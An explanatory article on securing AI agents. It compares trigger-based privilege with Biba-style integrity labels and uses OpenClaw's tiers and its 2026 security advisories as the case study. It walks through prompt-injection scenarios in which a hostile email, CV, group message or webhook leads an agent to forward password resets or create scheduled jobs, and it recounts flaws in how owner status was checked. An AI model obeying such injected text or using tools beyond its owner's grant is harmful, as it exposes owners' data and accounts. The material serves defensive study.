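# Assigning agent privileges by the provenance of the conversation

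## How trusted and untrusted text meet in one agent session

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which are functions that search the web, read a mailbox, edit files or move money. It acts for an owner, the person whose accounts it uses. It works in sessions, each of which is one running conversation between the agent and its inputs, with its own message history. The trigger that starts a session may be a message from the owner, a post in a group chat, a timer or a call from another program. In several agent systems, the trigger determines what the agent may do. The agent gets every tool and all the data when the owner starts the session, but little or nothing when a stranger does. This arrangement can be called origin-based privilege.

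Soon after an owner's session starts, the agent may open an email from a stranger or a web page that anyone could have edited. This is untrusted content, meaning any text that someone outside the trusted group could have written or altered. It now sits in the same history as the owner's request, but the agent still has the owner's privileges.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that turns this text into action. Software around the model sends it the conversation so far and a description of each available tool. The model returns either a final answer in prose, which ends the loop, or a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The software runs the requested tool, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again.

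Every message in the conversation has a role. The system message holds the developer's standing instructions, and the user message holds the task. Assistant messages record the model's output, including its tool requests, and tool messages record what the tools returned. The software stores these messages as a list, but before each query it joins them into one string with special markers between roles. The model then processes this string as a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

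The application runs the tool calls that the model proposes, so it can also refuse them. This makes it the natural place for a policy engine, which is ordinary code outside the model that allows a call, blocks it or refers it to a person. Because the software resends the history every time, an email that the agent read at its second step is still part of the input at its ninth, and there is no reliable way to tell which later choices it affected. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a security monitor at the boundary between agent and system, lists tracking individual values through a model's inference as an open problem.

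### Prompt injection, and why roles do not stop it

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes the agent act on an attacker's wishes instead of its user's. The text can arrive in the user's turn (direct injection) or in material the agent reads while it works (indirect injection). An attacker needs no access to the agent for an indirect injection. For example, a job applicant could hide a line in a CV that orders the model in a recruiter's scoring tool to approve it (David C, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025).

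Email makes it even easier to attack an agent. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) imagines an email to his own assistant claiming that he wants his password-reset emails forwarded to a given address and then deleted. The "trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate outward, and an assistant that can read and send email has all three.

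Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database executes part of the input. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the input is bound, so the database cannot parse the input as a command. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) group prompt injection with SQL injection, buffer overflows and other confusions of data with control. They explain that prompt injection resists this kind of fix because natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar by which a parser can tell code from data.

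Developers train models to use role markers to rank system messages above user messages and to treat tool output as information rather than instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these markers remain distinguishable inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to identify the marker from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was the same in every class, the probe could learn only from the markers' effect on the activations.

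In a test on a short conversation about gardening, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, the passages in which the model had reasoned to itself scored 85 percent as reasoning on the probe. They scored 83 percent with every marker removed. When the entire conversation was wrapped in user markers, which should have made it all register as user text, they still scored 85 percent as reasoning and only 2 percent as user text. The wording alone determined the classification. The same measure also predicts when attacks on agents succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the probe found the least confusion to 70 percent where it found the most. Style, like markers, is a clue to who is speaking, and an attacker can control it.

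Training can still make models much more resistant to injection, and failure rates from 2024 are a poor guide to current models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained only to attack other models. It succeeded against nearly every model OpenAI tested it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, and afterward only 0.05 percent of the attacker's direct injections succeeded against that model. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored above 97 percent on several benchmarks of indirect injection in browsing and developer tools.

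These rates are impressive, but an attacker can send as many emails as they like. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a thousand tries at 0.05 percent would get through at least once about 39 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Success rose with repeated attempts in results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, that Narisetty and colleagues quote from Anthropic. In coding environments, an automated attacker succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred.

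### Privilege by trigger, and the confused deputy

If the model cannot reliably tell who is speaking, the software can at least record who started the session. Four kinds of trigger cover most agents, and a cautious designer might treat them like this:

| Trigger | Who can supply the opening text | Privileges |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's message | The owner | All tools, private data |
| Group chat | Any member of the group | Replies in the group, shared files |
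| Automated event | The owner who set a timer, or whoever filled in the data that another program sends | Only the tools the job needs |
| Outside message | Anyone | A reply, or nothing |

The personal agent OpenClaw, for example, has separate privilege tiers for the owner, groups, webhooks (calls from other programs) and scheduled jobs. This works well when a stranger messages the agent and asks for the owner's calendar, because that session has no calendar tool, however the request is worded. Automated events are harder to classify. The owner may have set up the webhook that fires on every new support ticket, but a customer wrote the ticket.

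The scheme leaves open a problem known as the confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates it with a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. The operators gave a compiler permission to write files in its home directory, SYSX, so that it could collect usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the company's billing records.

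Every component did what its programmers intended. The compiler held authority from both the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, and it could not indicate which authority it was using for a given write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both designates a file and grants access to it. A user who wants output in a file must then hand over the right to write there, so a user without that right to the billing file could not have directed output to it.

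An agent in the owner's session is a deputy of this kind when it reads a stranger's mail, because it has the right to forward the owner's password resets and the stranger does not. The agent's case is worse than the compiler's because the compiler kept its user's input in a separate slot, as a file name, while the agent's model takes in the mail and the owner's request as one text. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason. He thinks a classical confused deputy can be repaired, but that with a model one can only limit the harm from the confusion.

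Even the owner's own message may contain text the owner didn't write. Costa and colleagues assume that user messages are trustworthy, which is the standard assumption in this literature. Narisetty and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when the user pastes in text from elsewhere. The owner is still correctly identified as the trigger, but someone else wrote part of the message.

### Denning's lattice of labels

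The theory for such mixtures dates from the 1970s, when it was developed mainly for military computer centres. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave it a general form. In this model, a system has objects that hold information (files, variables), processes that move it, and a finite set of security classes. The model also has a flow relation and a combining operator. The flow relation A → B means that information of class A may flow into class B. The combining operator A ⊕ B gives the class of anything computed from an input of class A and an input of class B.

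Write c(x) for the class of an object x. Then a program may store a value computed from a₁, …, aₙ in an object b only if

c(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ c(aₙ) → c(b).

Denning shows that ⊕ must be a least upper bound, the lowest class into which both inputs may flow. If a system permitted c := a + b but forbade c := a, anyone could set b to zero and run the permitted statement to get the forbidden result. A finite set of classes that satisfies such conditions forms a lattice, an ordering in which every pair of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.

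Her examples concern secrecy, so they fit a confidentiality label, which marks who may read a piece of data. An integrity label, which marks whether an untrusted party could have influenced the data, fits the same structure if the order allows trusted information to flow into an untrusted place but not the reverse. Combining trusted and untrusted data therefore gives an untrusted result (trusted ⊕ untrusted = untrusted). *Kairos* applies this rule to values in an agent, and FIDES, the planner that Costa and colleagues built, carries both kinds of label along with the data.

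Processes need classes too, and Denning allowed a process's class to come from either the clearance of the user who owns it or the history of what it has had access to. Fifty years later, the dispute about agents is almost entirely about the same choice. Origin-based privilege uses the owner to assign the class, while a context label, which is one label for everything the model has read so far in a session, uses the history.

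She also separated explicit flows from implicit ones. The statement "if a = 0 then b := c" copies c into b, which is an explicit flow. It also reveals something about a, which is an implicit flow. This happens even when nothing is copied, because a person who sees that b has not changed can conclude that a was not zero. Implicit flows are common in agents. A hostile mail can change whether the agent sends a message, or to whom, without any of the mail's words appearing in that message. A filter that searches outgoing text for the stranger's phrases would not detect this.

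### Biba's three policies

In 1977 K. J. Biba, at the MITRE Corporation, worked out what integrity levels should do in practice, and arrived at several policies that disagree with one another in an instructive way. A subject s is something active, such as a running program or, for present purposes, an agent session. An object o is something that a subject reads or modifies. Each has an integrity level, i(s) or i(o), and a higher level means more trustworthy. The three policies that matter here share one rule about writing:

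s may modify o only if i(o) ≤ i(s).

They part company over reading.

| Policy | When may s read o? | Level of s after reading o |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | Always | i(s), as before |
| Low-water mark | Always | min(i(s), i(o)) |
| Strict integrity | Only if i(s) ≤ i(o) | i(s), as before |

Under the low-water-mark and strict integrity policies, information provably never moves to a higher integrity level, however many subjects pass it on. If one subject reads o₁ and then modifies o₂, another reads o₂ and then modifies o₃, and so on to oₙ, then i(oₙ) ≤ i(o₁). When each subject writes, its level is no higher than that of the object it read, either because reading lowered the subject's level if it was higher (low-water mark) or because the subject could not otherwise have read the object (strict integrity). A subject can only modify objects at or below its own level, so each object in the chain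 has a level no higher than the one before it.

Under the ring policy, the first half of that proof is missing, so a subject can read data at the lowest integrity level and write at the highest. The policy assumes that subjects process their inputs correctly, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. That may well be a reasonable assumption for an accounting program that checks every field before using it. For a language model, it means assuming that the model will never mistake an email for an instruction.

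Origin-based privilege on its own is the ring policy. Let i(s) be the level of whoever triggered the session s, and let r(t) be the minimum level required for a tool call t. The software allows t when r(t) ≤ i(s). Neither level depends on what the session has read, so the allowed tool calls are fixed when the session is triggered, before any mail comes in.

David C relays a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. This is the low-water mark policy. *ClawMMU* (2026), a memory system for agents, uses the policy under its original name and gives each stored note the lowest authority of anything that went into it. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) uses strict integrity, so the model with privileges never sees untrusted content. But a computer screen shows trusted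 and untrusted material side by side, and treating the whole screen as untrusted would preserve integrity but make the agent useless. The design therefore masks the parts that other users could have written, and an injection can reach the model wherever the mask misses something.

### One mailbox under three rules

Suppose the owner tells the agent to summarise today's mail and send the summary to a colleague, a task similar to one that Costa and colleagues use. The owner has level 2, colleagues have level 1 and everyone else has level 0. Saving a draft for the owner to review requires level 0, sending mail to a colleague requires level 1, and sending mail to an outside address or deleting mail requires level 2.

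The inbox holds three items: a note the owner wrote to himself (level 2), a progress update from a colleague (level 1), and an email from a stranger (level 0) with a request, similar to Willison's example, to forward the password resets and delete them. The owner triggered the session, so it starts at level 2 under every policy.

| Step | Ring | Low-water mark | Strict integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
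| Owner's request | Level 2: every action open | Level 2: every action open | Level 2: every action open |
| Read owner's note (2) | Level 2: every action open | min(2, 2) = 2: every action open | 2 ≤ 2 holds, agent reads it; level 2 |
| Read colleague's update (1) | Level 2: every action open | min(2, 1) = 1: draft, mail to colleague | 2 ≤ 1 fails, no reading; level 2 |
| Read stranger's mail (0) | Level 2: every action open | min(1, 0) = 0: draft only | 2 ≤ 0 fails, no reading; level 2 |
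| Mail summary to colleague (needs 1) | 1 ≤ 2 holds: mail goes out | 1 ≤ 0 fails: no mail | 1 ≤ 2 holds: mail goes out, covering one item of three |

Under the ring policy, the errand succeeds, and the attack may too. Forwarding the password resets requires level 2, which the session has, so the policy engine allows it. Whether the attack succeeds therefore depends entirely on whether the model tries to forward the emails.

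The low-water mark blocks both the theft and the errand, leaving a draft that the owner can read and send himself. Doing so is an endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. The engine would have allowed the mail if the agent had summarised the first two items and sent that summary before opening the third. Once the agent has opened the third item, nothing within the session raises its level again. Biba saw that a subject could lock itself out of its own work in this way, and that the only recovery was to restart it. People who build agents call this tendency label creep. Restarting does not make the old session's output trusted. The session at level 0 could write only to places at level 0, so a new session falls to 0 when it reads the draft.

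Strict integrity keeps the hostile mail away from the model, but it leaves out so much that the result is barely a summary. A better choice is to start the session at level 1, below what the owner's identity would justify. The agent can then read the note and the colleague's update and mail the colleague, but it cannot send anything to outside addresses. The summary omits only the stranger's mail. This is probably the best outcome for this inbox, but it requires someone to know in advance that the stranger does not matter, when the stranger may be a new client.

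Confidentiality labels, not these levels, determine whether the colleague should see the owner's private note. A session can pass every integrity check and still send a secret to the wrong person.

### What the stricter rules cost

Researchers usually measure this trade-off between safety and usefulness with the *AgentDojo* benchmark (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel environments and hides an attacker's instructions in the data that the tools return. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairings of a task with an attack; *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 pairings in version 1.2.1. Its metrics are the share of tasks an agent completes without any attack, the share it completes under attack, and the share of attacks that reach their goal.

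Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, tested a low-water-mark policy on the Slack part of the benchmark, which pairs 21 user tasks with 5 attacks. In their system, the agent writes small programs, and each running program carries a label that drops whenever the program reads from a less trusted source. A program that fetches a page from a dubious website and then tries to write to the user stops with an error at the write. With the policy switched off, all four models tested (Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5) resisted all 105 attacks, so the benchmark's stock attacks can no longer show whether a policy prevents attacks on models this good.

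So Zhou and colleagues simulated the failure. Whenever part of the agent read data containing an injection, they replaced its whole prompt with that data, which left it with only the attacker's instructions. Up to 42 percent of injections then succeeded without the policy, depending on the model, and none succeeded with it in 735 runs per model. The 42 percent figure indicates how much an attacker can do once the model's own resistance has failed and there is no other defense. It doesn't estimate how often agents fail in use, because the experiment removes that resistance by construction. Under attack, the policy also reduced the number of tasks Opus 4.7 completed from 523 to 351 out of 735, and the number GPT 5.4 completed from 558 to 338.

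## OpenClaw's tiers: owner, group, webhook and scheduled job

OpenClaw is a widely used open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and answers through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Discord. A program called the gateway sits between those apps and the language model. It receives each message, assigns it to a session, builds the list of tools for that turn and runs the tools the model calls. A turn is one incoming message or event and everything the agent does in response. The gateway is the policy engine, and most of its checks concern where a message came from.

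### From a direct message to a tool call

When someone messages the agent, for example on Telegram, the gateway checks the sender first. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* lists four policies for this check. Under the default policy, pairing, an unknown sender gets a code that expires after an hour, and the agent ignores them until the owner approves it. The allowlist policy blocks unknown senders without offering a code, and the disabled policy ignores all direct messages. The open policy admits anyone, but only if the owner has also put an asterisk in the channel's allowlist, which makes it hard to open the agent to the public by accident.

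Next the gateway picks a session. By default, every direct message goes into one main session, whichever app it came through and whichever approved person sent it. This suits a single owner, who can start a conversation on one app and continue it on another. But OpenClaw's *Session management* warns that when two people use the agent, one could see the other's private messages. The `dmScope` setting can instead give each sender one session across all apps, a separate session for each app (recommended when several people write to the agent), or a separate session for each combination of app and receiving account.

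OpenClaw's *Configuration — chat commands* describes a list of owners, `ownerAllowFrom`, that is separate from the lists of people who may only talk to the agent or give it ordinary commands. If the owner list is empty when someone approves a pairing code from the command line, OpenClaw adds the newly approved sender to it. Later approvals only let the sender talk to the agent. A person who set up the agent and approved a friend's phone before their own would therefore make the friend the owner.

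The gateway withholds two built-in tools from everyone except the owner, regardless of the configuration. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* gives the reasons. The first tool, also named `gateway`, installs updates and reads the system's configuration, which can expose secrets. Earlier versions could also change the configuration, and an advisory in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes how a prompt-injected model could use that to save unsafe settings. The second tool, `cron`, creates scheduled jobs that keep running after the conversation ends.

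The shell is not one of these two tools, although it can run any command on the owner's computer and by default does so without asking for approval. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority to use them. An approved friend can therefore ask the agent to run a command or read a file, unless the owner has restricted the friend's tools. By default, the owner and other approved senders have nearly the same tools.

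The last layer is a sandbox, an isolated environment (by default a Docker container) where tools run separately from the owner's files. Sandboxing is off by default, but an owner can turn it on for every session or, with the `non-main` setting, for every session except the main one. OpenClaw's *Groups* suggests the second option for people whose direct messages are private and whose groups are public, because the main session then keeps its full set of tools on the host computer while group sessions run in containers with a short list of tools.

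Whether a message is handled in the sandbox depends on its session, not its sender. Under the default routing, an approved friend's direct messages go to the main session, so they are handled outside the sandbox, like the owner's. Giving each sender a separate session fixes this, but it probably also puts the owner's messages in the sandbox, because the main session has a fixed name, according to OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend*, and per-sender sessions have other names.

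### Group messages and the text around them

A group message passes through more checks. The gateway first applies the group policy, which by default admits only groups and senders on an allowlist. It then checks whether the message mentions the agent. If not, the gateway normally stores the message as context for later without starting a turn. Each group has its own session.

The owner can restrict the tools for a whole group and make exceptions for particular senders. In one sample configuration, only one named user in a Telegram group has shell access. If a restricted member gets the agent to start a helper session, the helper keeps the member's restrictions, and a later turn by someone with more privileges does not lift them. OpenClaw thus propagates the requester's permissions, but it has no comparable mechanism for restrictions that follow the text itself.

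For example, an agent might be in a group chat with its owner and twelve neighbours, all of whom may talk to it. One neighbour, without mentioning the agent, posts a message telling any assistant in the chat to set up a nightly job that posts the owner's calendar. The gateway stores the message. That evening, the owner mentions the agent and asks what they missed. The owner is now the requester, so the tool list includes `cron` unless another rule removes it, and the model's input includes the neighbour's message.

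OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines* acknowledges that owner status and per-sender tool limits depend on who triggered the current turn and "do not authenticate or sanitize other content in that model prompt". That content includes quoted messages, earlier group history, forwarded text, fetched pages, attachments and tool results. The document therefore recommends these controls as one layer of defense, not as a way to isolate hostile users from one another.

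This is Biba's ring policy, with the turn as the subject. The level drops when a neighbour speaks and goes back up when the owner does, even though the model still reads everyone's text in the history. A low-water mark would have left the session at the neighbours' level. The sandboxed-group pattern would also have stopped this attack, because its sample configuration denies `cron` and `gateway` to every sandboxed session, even during the owner's own turns. This is like starting the mailbox session at level 1, since the owner gives up some privilege in advance because of who else is in the group.

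The documentation names the two things that differed in this example. *Trigger authorization* determines who can make the agent act. *Context visibility* determines which surrounding text from the chat reaches the model, such as thread history, quotes and forwarded messages. The allowlists control only trigger authorization. By default, the model also receives quoted and historical text from people who are not allowed to trigger the agent.

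The `contextVisibility` setting can filter that text. Its default, `all`, keeps everything. The `allowlist` mode keeps only text from approved senders, and `allowlist_quote` also keeps the one message that the current message explicitly replies to. This lets an owner reply to a stranger's message with "what does this mean?" and have the agent read it, but the stranger may have written that message for the agent.

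Even the strictest mode would not have helped the owner in the neighbours' case, because the hostile neighbour was an approved sender. The filter also covers only what the chat app supplies, so it does not block a web page that the agent opens during the turn.

### Webhooks, mail and timers

A webhook call must carry a secret token. The token lets the call in but, according to OpenClaw's webhook reference, does not authenticate a sender. A customer's support ticket can therefore arrive in a call with a valid token.

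An ordinary webhook run gets a fresh session unless the owner has configured it to continue an earlier one. In either case, its tools come from the policy of the agent that handles it. A second kind of call, the wake call, delivers its text to the agent's main session unless the caller is allowed to name another. A wake call can therefore put outside text directly into the history that the owner's direct messages use.

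OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* describes how the gateway wraps incoming outside text in boundary markers that label it external and untrusted. The gateway also deletes strings that imitate the role markers of common open-weight models. Some software for hosting these models would otherwise treat the strings as real markers, so the sender of an email could forge a system message. The wrapper is a weaker defense because it depends on the model treating the marked text as untrusted, and Ye and colleagues found that a passage's wording can outweigh the markers around it.

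Incoming Gmail takes the same route. Google notifies a small watcher program, which forwards the new mail to the gateway. The gateway starts a separate run for each email, in a session named after that email. Two hostile emails therefore don't share a conversation, and neither run starts with the owner's chat history in its input.

Handling email in a separate conversation does not reduce the agent's privileges. Unless the owner routes mail elsewhere, it goes to the default agent, with that agent's usual tools and workspace, as OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers* warns. A stranger who messages the agent on Telegram receives only a pairing code, but the same stranger can start a run of the default agent by sending an email. The watcher excludes spam, but the documented route does not require the owner to approve the sender. By default, an agent outside the sandbox can also use its session tools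 to read the transcripts of every other session on the gateway, so the conversations are not fully separate.

The developers recommend a dedicated reader agent for mail. In their sample configuration, the reader runs every session in a sandbox without access to the host's workspace. Its only tool reports the session's status. It needs at least one because the gateway aborts any run without tools before the model sees the email. The hook cannot select any other agent. The reader's instructions are to summarise the message as untrusted data and to ignore any links or instructions in it. The gateway does not announce the result anywhere. Owners are supposed to test the setup by emailing themselves a harmless instruction.

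The design is sound up to this point, because an injection that completely takes over the reader agent can produce little more than a false summary. The next piece of advice, to pass the summary to the main agent, creates a problem. A stranger's email shaped that summary, so it is still at level 0 under Biba's rule, yet the main agent reads it with the owner's tools available. A hostile email could get the reader agent to report that the owner's bank needs a document by tonight.

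The developers advise limiting which agents may message each other, but this doesn't change what the messages contain. The owner also has to restrict the session tools, because otherwise a main agent outside the sandbox can open the reader agent's transcript and read the original email.

Scheduled jobs, which OpenClaw now calls automations, seem the safest trigger in one respect, because no stranger writes the opening text. A job can run in a fresh session, in the main session, in the session where someone created it, or in a named session that persists between runs. OpenClaw resets several things for a fresh session, including the origin and any permission to run commands outside the sandbox. A named session lets a daily report build on the previous day's, but text the agent read on Monday may still be in its input on Friday.

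A job is also only as trustworthy as the turn that created it. When the model calls `cron`, the gateway checks that the owner triggered the current turn, but it cannot check whether the idea for the job came from the owner or from a web page the agent had just read. If the page was the source, the job will repeat the attacker's instruction every night without further prompting. For this reason the developers advise denying `cron`, `gateway` and the tools for starting and messaging other sessions to any agent that handles untrusted content. That includes any personal agent that reads mail or browses the web, so following the advice literally would remove both owner-only tools from the agent the owner talks to most.

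The table lists the five routes under default routing. The session column also shows where tools run once the owner has turned on the `non-main` sandbox.

| Trigger | Who can start a turn | Session | Tools | Outside text that can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct message | Approved senders | Main, shared; on the host | Agent's policy; `gateway` and `cron` for owners only | Forwarded messages, pages, files |
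| Group message | Approved senders in approved groups, usually by mentioning the agent | One per group; sandbox | Agent's, group's and sender's policies; `gateway` and `cron` for owners only | Group history, quotes, pages |
| Webhook | Any program with the token | Fresh (sandbox); main for wake calls (host) | Target agent's policy | The whole payload |
| Gmail | Anyone who emails the address | One per email; sandbox | Default agent's policy, unless routed to a reader | The whole email |
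| Scheduled job | A timer that an owner or administrator set | Usually fresh (sandbox); main if chosen (host) | Agent's policy | Anything the job reads; earlier runs in a named session |

### One trust boundary per gateway

Despite these layers, OpenClaw's developers support only one trust boundary per gateway, meaning a single person or a team whose members trust one another. People who might attack each other need separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines. A session's key identifies the session for routing and doesn't authorize anything, so the developers close reports that treat the lack of a permission check on the key as a vulnerability. They also close reports of prompt injection that don't show a bypass of a policy, login or sandbox.

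OpenClaw's developers say most failures happen because someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked. They therefore advise the owner to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to rely on the model last, assuming that an attacker can manipulate it. Because they already assume this, the maintainers learn nothing new from a report that a web page fooled the model, and they may have no gateway code to change in response. They can repair a failed check, however, and in February 2026 they patched one in the enforcement of owner-only tools (OSV, 2026).

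This seems a reasonable rule for sorting bug reports, but it leaves a gap in the owner's protection, which the developers acknowledge in their guidance on prompt injection. Even if only the owner can message the agent, they write, "The content itself is a threat surface, not just the sender." The owner's only protections against hostile content are the limits on what the agent can do and the model's own resistance.

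The developers cite encouraging results from a public contest with 272,000 attacks on agents in 41 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models are now available. However, the contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent both did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. An agent that openly emailed out the owner's files would not have counted, even though the damage would be the same. The developers also cite success rates above 80 percent for people who adapt their attacks to a particular defense.

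The default limits on what the agent can do fit poorly with the advice to assume a manipulated model. OpenClaw's *Security* calls the defaults conservative, which is fair for who can reach the agent by chat. But by default the sandbox is off, the shell needs no approval, and an agent with the messaging tool can write to other conversations and apps. If the agent opens a hostile page in the main session, all three parts of Willison's trifecta are then present.

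The hardened configuration reverses most of this. It gives each direct-message sender a separate session, restricts the agent to a messaging profile, and blocks its access to the shell, file tools and automation. An injection can do much less under these restrictions, but the agent also can't edit files or run commands for its owner.

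## How OpenClaw's owner status reached the wrong runs: the 2026 advisories

OpenClaw uses a single true-or-false value, `senderIsOwner`, to decide whether a run of the agent counts as the owner's. When it is true, the gateway adds the owner-only tools, which in early 2026 were `cron`, `gateway` and a tool for logging in to WhatsApp, according to OSV. From February to July 2026, the project's security advisories described a series of cases in which the value was wrongly true, or in which someone else's text was treated as the owner's.

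An advisory is a public notice of a flaw that lists the affected versions and the fix. Many flaws also get a CVE number, which identifies them in an international catalogue. OpenClaw's version numbers begin with the year and month, so 2026.2.13 is a February 2026 release.

The advisories are good evidence of how origin labels fail, because each identifies a specific mistake and its fix, but they give little information about harm. In GCVE's *CVE-2026-43566* (2026), which covers one of the flaws below, the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none". But CISA made that entry within hours of the record's publication, and OpenClaw runs on people's own computers, where an attack may leave no trace that anyone collects. The advisories also can't show whether OpenClaw is worse than other agents, because its code is open and several security teams have searched it, while the maker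 of a closed product can fix the same mistake without telling anyone.

The sample also leaves out attacks that work through the owner's own session with every label correct, because the maintainers close such reports.

### Missing labels and a generous default

One OpenClaw session can message another with the `sessions_send` tool. Before version 2026.2.13, the gateway stored such a message in the receiving session under the `user` role, with no record of where it came from. CIRCL's *GHSA-W5C7-9QQW-6645* (2026), the Luxembourg incident response centre's copy of the 18 February advisory, compares the flaw to the confused deputy problem. Any code that treated the `user` role as proof of a person's authority would have accepted another session's instructions as that person's.

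The fix added metadata called `inputProvenance`. When one session messages another, the gateway now marks the message as `inter_session` and saves the mark with it. The role is still `user` because model providers expect the standard roles. Code that reads transcripts or builds memories checks the mark and no longer treats these messages as coming from a person. The gateway also adds a short note to the model's input identifying the message as from another session.

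The mark is reliable for the code but less so for the model, which receives it as ordinary text. It also records a message's route, not its integrity. A reader agent's summary of a stranger's email would be marked `inter_session`, and so would a summary of the owner's notes. To tell them apart, the gateway would have to record what the sending session had read.

Some outside text even reached parts of the prompt that rank above the user. According to one OpenClaw advisory listed by GitLab, a Slack channel's topic or description could enter the system prompt. Anyone who could edit either could therefore add text where the developer's instructions belong.

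The next flaw was in how OpenClaw handles Discord voice channels, where it works from a transcript of what people say. In version 2026.3.1, the code for voice transcripts started a run without specifying `senderIsOwner`, and the function it called treated a missing value as true, so anyone speaking in the channel could reach `gateway` and `cron`. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32035* (2026) dates the advisory to 3 March, and version 2026.3.2 fixed the flaw.

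The default may have been harmless when only the owner's own commands used that function, but it became dangerous when another part of the program called the function without supplying the value. In an assessment reproduced by the security company Mondoo, the maintainers accepted the report because the owner-only policy should apply to every kind of chat. They lowered its severity from high to medium because they design OpenClaw for one trusted operator.

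A check like this fails open, meaning that it grants access when information is missing. OpenClaw has changed other checks to fail closed, so that they refuse access instead. One involved Dreaming, a memory feature that a connected program can switch on or off. If the program had no recorded permissions, the gateway used to silently allow the change. OpenClaw's release notes for 2026.4.10 say that it now treats such a program as unprivileged.

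### Labels that the sender supplied, and labels that spread

A provenance label offers little protection if the sender can write it. The gateway's `chat.send` function was meant to accept some provenance fields only from clients that used ACP, a protocol for connecting agents to other software. But the gateway identified those clients by how they described themselves when they connected, so a client could falsely claim to use ACP and supply fields that the gateway should have refused. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41299* (2026), dated 31 March, classes this as spoofing and as reliance on untrusted input in a security decision. The flaw affected all versions before 2026.3.28.

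A similar weakness affected human senders. According to GitLab, the Telegram allowlist could match a person's username instead of their permanent numeric ID. If an approved person changed their username, a stranger could take the old one and get past the allowlist.

Other labels were correct where the owner set them but also took effect elsewhere. An asterisk in `ownerAllowFrom`, the list of owners, matches everyone. Before version 2026.4.25, a sender using web chat or an internal command path could inherit an asterisk from another channel and run commands as an owner. OSV's *CVE-2026-53854* (2026), published on 16 June, rates the flaw as medium. This setting is risky in any channel, but an owner who accepted the risk in one channel had not accepted it in the others.

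GitLab describes how an iMessage group with an allowlist could admit people whom the owner had approved only for direct messages, through pairing. An owner might let a colleague message the agent privately but not want that colleague to trigger it in a family group.

Owner status could also pass from one sender to another in the same queue. When several messages arrive while the agent is busy, the gateway can collect them and process them together. Before version 2026.4.14, the whole batch could run with the owner status and command approvals of the last message. If a neighbour posted in a group and the owner posted a moment later, the neighbour's message could run as the owner's. The fix, described in OpenClaw's release notes, splits the batch wherever the sender or permissions change.

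After the fix, OpenClaw handles the neighbour's message in a separate turn without owner status, but the message stays in the history that the model reads during the owner's turn.

### A webhook run with the owner's tools

OpenClaw can hand a run to another agent program that it starts from the command line. That program reaches OpenClaw's tools over a local connection using MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way to offer tools to models. In affected versions, the connection carried the owner's authority even when a webhook had started the run. *CVE-2026-53814* in the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions before 2026.5.20 as affected. The flaw did not affect owners who had webhooks turned off.

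An attacker needed a valid webhook token to start such a run directly. Corgea's *OpenClaw* describes a proof of concept in which the run reached persistent scheduled jobs, which only the owner should have been able to change. The fix arrived in May, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-53814* (2026) dates its copy of the advisory to 2 July. Arawa's mid-June entry, *CVE-2026-53814* (2026), also lists exploitation as "none".

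The gateway had already checked the webhook token, so information about the run's origin was available, but the second route to the tools did not use it. A policy engine that checks origin has to do so on every path from a run to a tool, including paths through other programs.

An earlier webhook flaw, as GitLab explains, let a caller with the token send a message to any session they chose, including the owner's.

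### The heartbeat

The longest series of fixes concerned the heartbeat, a turn that OpenClaw started on its own so the agent could report anything that needed attention. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* says that heartbeats usually run every 30 minutes and, by default, in the agent's main session, where the owner's direct messages also go. The gateway could start a heartbeat early if a background command finished or a webhook call arrived. It queued a short text about each event for the model to read during the heartbeat.

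No person sends a heartbeat, so `senderIsOwner` has no obvious correct value. Up to version 2026.3.28, the run inherited owner status from its session, even though the event queue could contain text from strangers. Inheriting that status might be reasonable for a timer that the owner set, but a background command that downloads a page or prints a log may output text that anyone could have written. According to GitLab's *GHSA-xgwg-m42c-8q62* (2026), people not on the Slack allowlist could also add events to the queue before version 2026.2.26, for example by editing or deleting messages.

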